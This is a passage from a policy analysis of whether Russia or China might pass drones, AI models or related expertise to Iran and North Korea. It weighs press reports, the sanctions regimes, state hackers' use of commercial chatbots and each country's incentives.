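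There is also good evidence that Russia sent drone parts. *Long Overlooked, Caspian Sea Provides Strategic Trade Route to Iran* (Kulish, MacFarquhar and Barnes, 2026) cites US officials who said Russia was shipping them across the Caspian Sea. In August NBC News reported on a European government document that listed drone components, ammunition and TNT among the cargoes.

According to *Russia helps Iran sharpen its sword* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026), the parts probably include Kometa antennas. A Kometa combines the signals from several small antennas to block whatever comes from a jammer's direction while still receiving satellite signals. Western intelligence analysts suspect that Iran used Shaheds with Russian improvements to hit the CIA station in Riyadh in March. The known improvements therefore concern satellite navigation more than AI.

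The evidence that Russia has sent Iran complete drones is weaker. In March a European official told the Associated Press that a shipment seemed to be on its way, perhaps hidden in aid convoys (The Washington Times (2026)). In WTOP's version of the story, a second official said their country had been unable to confirm any such transfer. The Middle East Institute states that Russia has delivered fibre-optic drone components, but the GRU document only proposes such a delivery. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, has used fibre-optic drones against Israel, though their source is uncertain. Raufoglu (2026), in *Is Putin's 'Caspian Express' A New Lifeline Between Russia And Iran?*, stresses that outsiders mostly do not know what the ships on the Caspian carry.

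Russia has been slower with its most valuable weapons. In 2022 it was already training Iranian pilots on the Su-35 fighter, and leaked documents describe a sale of 48, but by August 2026 it still had not fulfilled the deal. A reported contract for 500 shoulder-fired missile launchers runs until 2029. Neither Russia nor China has shown any public sign of supplying the new long-range air defences Iran badly needs.

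It is unclear what Iran gives Russia in return for all this. Russia owes Iran for the Shahed, and Middle East Forum's *How Iran and Russia Trade Nuclear and Drone Technology to Bypass Sanctions* argues that the two countries increasingly settle their debts with technology. The article relies on leaked company records from Alabuga, the industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds Gerans. It says only that Moscow "may have" passed nuclear expertise to Iran in this way, and Middle East Forum campaigns for tougher sanctions.

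### North Koreans in Russia's drone factories

Large numbers of North Korean workers are learning to build drones at Alabuga. The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that up to 12,000 North Koreans had been assigned there. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of countries that tracks violations of UN sanctions on North Korea, estimates that up to 25,000 work across Russia's drone industry, according to The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026).

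The second figure looks high, because Russia hosted only 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers of all kinds at the end of 2025. It could be accurate only if many more have arrived since then or nearly all of them build drones. Both figures are upper limits, so the true number could be much smaller. But even a few hundred experienced workers could help North Korea set up a production line.

Factory workers learn to mould airframes, fit engines and check quality. They learn much less about software, since they can install an AI module without seeing how its software was trained. North Korea would need help from Russian engineers, or Russian combat recordings, to learn to adapt recognition software to South Korean and American vehicles.

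*'Very dangerous moment'* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that in October Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russia was sharing jet-powered drone technology with North Korea. The Jerusalem Post's *Volodymyr Zelensky* reports only that Russia may have done this, in return for North Korea's help in Ukraine. Zelensky has an interest in alarming South Korea and Japan, but the claim is plausible because Russia owes North Korea a lot. North Korea has sent troops, weapons and, according to a Ukrainian intelligence official quoted in Defense News' *How North Korean forces are bolstering Russia's war against Ukraine* (2026), a missile unit. Zelensky also warned that Moscow was preparing to recruit another 10,000 North Korean military personnel.

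Russia may already have shared something more sensitive than a model with North Korea. South Korea's military chief said Russian technology had possibly gone into the Hwasong-20, North Korea's newest intercontinental missile. If so, reluctance to share dangerous technology would not by itself stop Moscow from giving North Korea a model.

North Korea's own military AI seems to be at an early stage. Its state media have shown Kim Jong Un inspecting supposedly AI-guided attack drones, but T2COM thinks such announcements are probably mostly propaganda. It found no evidence that North Korea had offered Russia any AI-enabled weapons.

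### Chinese co-authors, and little else

China's known AI ties with North Korea are mainly academic. In a January 2024 study for 38 North cited by T2COM, Hyuk Kim found that North Korean AI researchers had worked with foreign scholars, including some in China. North Korean research covered civilian subjects such as nuclear reactor safety, but also war games in which a program learns by trial and error. Kim warned that such collaboration could pass on sensitive knowledge even if nobody shipped goods. But as with the Chinese-Russian drone papers, joint authorship proves only that the researchers were in contact.

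T2COM also cites an August 2025 report that China and North Korea had introduced AI-based surveillance at their border and were sharing information about unusual activity. This would suit both governments, since Beijing wants to prevent a large influx of refugees and Pyongyang wants to keep its people from leaving.

China has been cautious about arming North Korea. After the North's 2016 nuclear test, China enforced UN sanctions by restricting jet fuel exports, according to the CRINK Alliance Project's *U.S. Adversaries Deepening Defense-Industrial Integration, Dual-Use Technology Transfers* (2026). The US Army report concludes that Pyongyang learned from such experiences to accept foreign components and know-how only on terms it controls. North Korea would therefore probably want a model's weights, while China, if it helped at all, would prefer hosted access it could cut off.

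### What they can get without a patron

Iranian and North Korean engineers can download the same Chinese models that Russian engineers can. They can also download GigaChat 4, because Sberbank has published its weights. Moscow therefore has little to offer them in language models, since its best public model is already free and Chinese developers publish better ones.

Chips are a bigger obstacle than money. One Russian cloud company estimates that deploying a leading model in Russia costs about $460,000 on average. Iran's sovereign wealth fund has put more than $100 million into AI projects, enough for over 200 deployments at that price. North Korean workers abroad earned as much as $800 million for their government in a year, and less than a thousandth of that would pay for one deployment. Both countries would probably pay more than Russia does, and they would have to smuggle in the processors.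 But either could run a small model like the one T-Bank runs on a single Nvidia H100.

The hardware for an autonomous drone is even easier to get, as the V2U's cheap AI module shows. But Iran and North Korea would still lack recordings of real targets and people who know how to make the system work in combat. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, expects many of the most significant transfers between Russia, Iran and North Korea to be lessons from their wars rather than large weapons. If he is right, a Russian archive of drone footage would be more useful to Iran or North Korea than a general-purpose model.

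It is harder to keep a determined user off a hosted service. In January 2025 Google reported that Iran's state-backed hackers used its Gemini model more than any other country's, including to research defence organisations and software flaws. North Korean hackers used Gemini to look for jobs and draft cover letters, probably to help place secret workers in Western companies. Google thought the model saved these groups time but did not give them new abilities.

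In August 2025, Anthropic described a case of more complete reliance, in which North Korean workers used its Claude model to win and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. Some apparently could not write code or communicate professionally in English without it. Their wages help pay for North Korea's weapons, so a commercial chatbot supported the regime even though it was not used in a weapon.

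These reports cover only the users the companies caught, and they exclude models that run on an operator's own computers. They still show how hard it is to exclude two heavily sanctioned countries. China's draft export rules would not restrict hosted access.

### What the law forbids

UN sanctions on North Korea are strict and legally settled. The Security Council has banned all arms sales to the country and any related training or advice. In 2016 it also told governments to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people whom North Korea officially sponsors, except in medicine. Joint work in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing needs approval from the Council's sanctions committee. In other fields, which would include much AI research, a government can allow joint work if it decides that the work will not help North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes and notifies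 the committee.

A private transfer of a frontier model to a North Korean state laboratory would be very hard to justify legally. The labour rules are equally clear and required countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. Enforcement is much weaker. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of sanctions experts, and China abstained. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team took over part of the panel's work, but Russia and China are not members.

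Countries disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran still apply. The Security Council had lifted most of them under the 2015 nuclear deal, which allowed any party to bring them back if Iran broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany began that process in August 2025, and a month later they and the United States declared the old resolutions back in force. Russia and China call the move invalid and say the Council's restrictions expired in October 2025.

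The United States holds, according to VOA, that every UN member must block certain conventional weapons, and related training, advice and services, from reaching Iran. Software for guiding a missile would probably be covered, but a general-purpose model might not be unless the supplier also helped adapt it for weapons. Russia and China hold that these UN rules no longer exist. Either country could also veto any attempt by the Security Council to punish it, so a supplier has more to fear from American sanctions than from the UN.

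### Would either patron want to?

China has a strong commercial reason not to give Iran a model that would help it choose targets or attack computer networks. China is the largest trading partner of the Gulf states and the largest buyer of their oil, and Iran has attacked several of those states. TEE-01B also photographed a container port, a desalination plant and an aluminium smelter in the region. A Chinese model that helped Iran strike such places would damage China's own suppliers.

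American threats have restrained China only partly. In April Trump warned that China would face "big problems" if it gave Iran air defences. Three months later Reuters reported that Iran would soon receive the first of 300 to 400 Chinese shoulder-fired missiles. If that report is right, Beijing will take some risks for Tehran. But the missiles have a short range and can each be fired only once, while Iran could copy an AI model and use it for years.

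North Korea is China's only formal treaty ally, and Beijing does not want its government to collapse. A frontier model would do little to prevent that, since food, fuel and trade matter much more. The model could also provoke a crisis on China's border. North Korean hackers steal money from foreign banks and cryptocurrency companies, and a major theft carried out with a private Chinese model could lead the United States to sanction its developer. China might also become a target, since North Korea guards its independence from Beijing.

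Russia has better reasons than China to be generous. According to FDD's Long War Journal, Russian aid to Iran costs little, while the war in the Gulf raises the price of Russian oil and uses up Patriot missiles that Ukraine needs. Russia depends even more directly on North Korean soldiers and workers, and a treaty binds it to defend North Korea. However, it can offer both partners things they need more urgently in return, such as explosives, air defences and missile expertise.

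### If Russia passed on a Chinese model

Chinese technology already moves through Russia towards Iran. UNITED24 Media's *Chinese Jet Engines Gave Russia's Geran Drones a Deadlier Upgrade* reports that early jet-powered Gerans had engines from the Chinese company Telefly, and that Russia now makes its own version with Chinese parts. If Russia sends the drones Iran has requested, they will probably contain Chinese parts. Iran has also shared fibre-optic drone technology with its allies elsewhere in the Middle East, according to the Middle East Institute.

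A model file would be easier to pass on than an engine, and Russia might be tempted if North Korea offered another 10,000 soldiers for a model. But Russia would risk angering China, which supplies its arms factories. If it gave a model to Iran, it would also lose control of a secret hacking tool, because Israeli and American spies have penetrated Iran deeply and could find the model there.

Russia could avoid most of these drawbacks by running the model itself and giving its partners only the results, such as a list of software flaws or an analysis of satellite pictures. It already does this with its satellites, whose images it shares with Iran. Sharing results would also be harder for Beijing to detect than transferring the weights, and it seems much more likely, at least while Russia depends on China.

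China could try to deter Russia from passing the model on by marking Russia's copy with tiny changes to the weights. These would hardly affect the model's answers but would identify the file if it turned up elsewhere. This would work only if China obtained the leaked copy, and further training could weaken the mark. The mark also would not reveal that Russia was sharing the model's results without the model itself.

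Beijing would therefore have to treat a transfer to Russia as a possible transfer to Iran and North Korea. If it put the chance of each at 10 percent and thought the two were independent, the chance that at least one of them would get the model would be 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), not counting theft or any transfer onward by Iran. A Chinese official might accept that risk for a drone engine, but probably not for a model that could find unknown flaws in Chinese banks' software.

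Sharing a model with Russia is least dangerous when its developer is about to publish it, because Iran and North Korea would soon have it anyway. But Russia would only need to ask for models that China considers too dangerous to publish, and sharing those carries the greatest danger.
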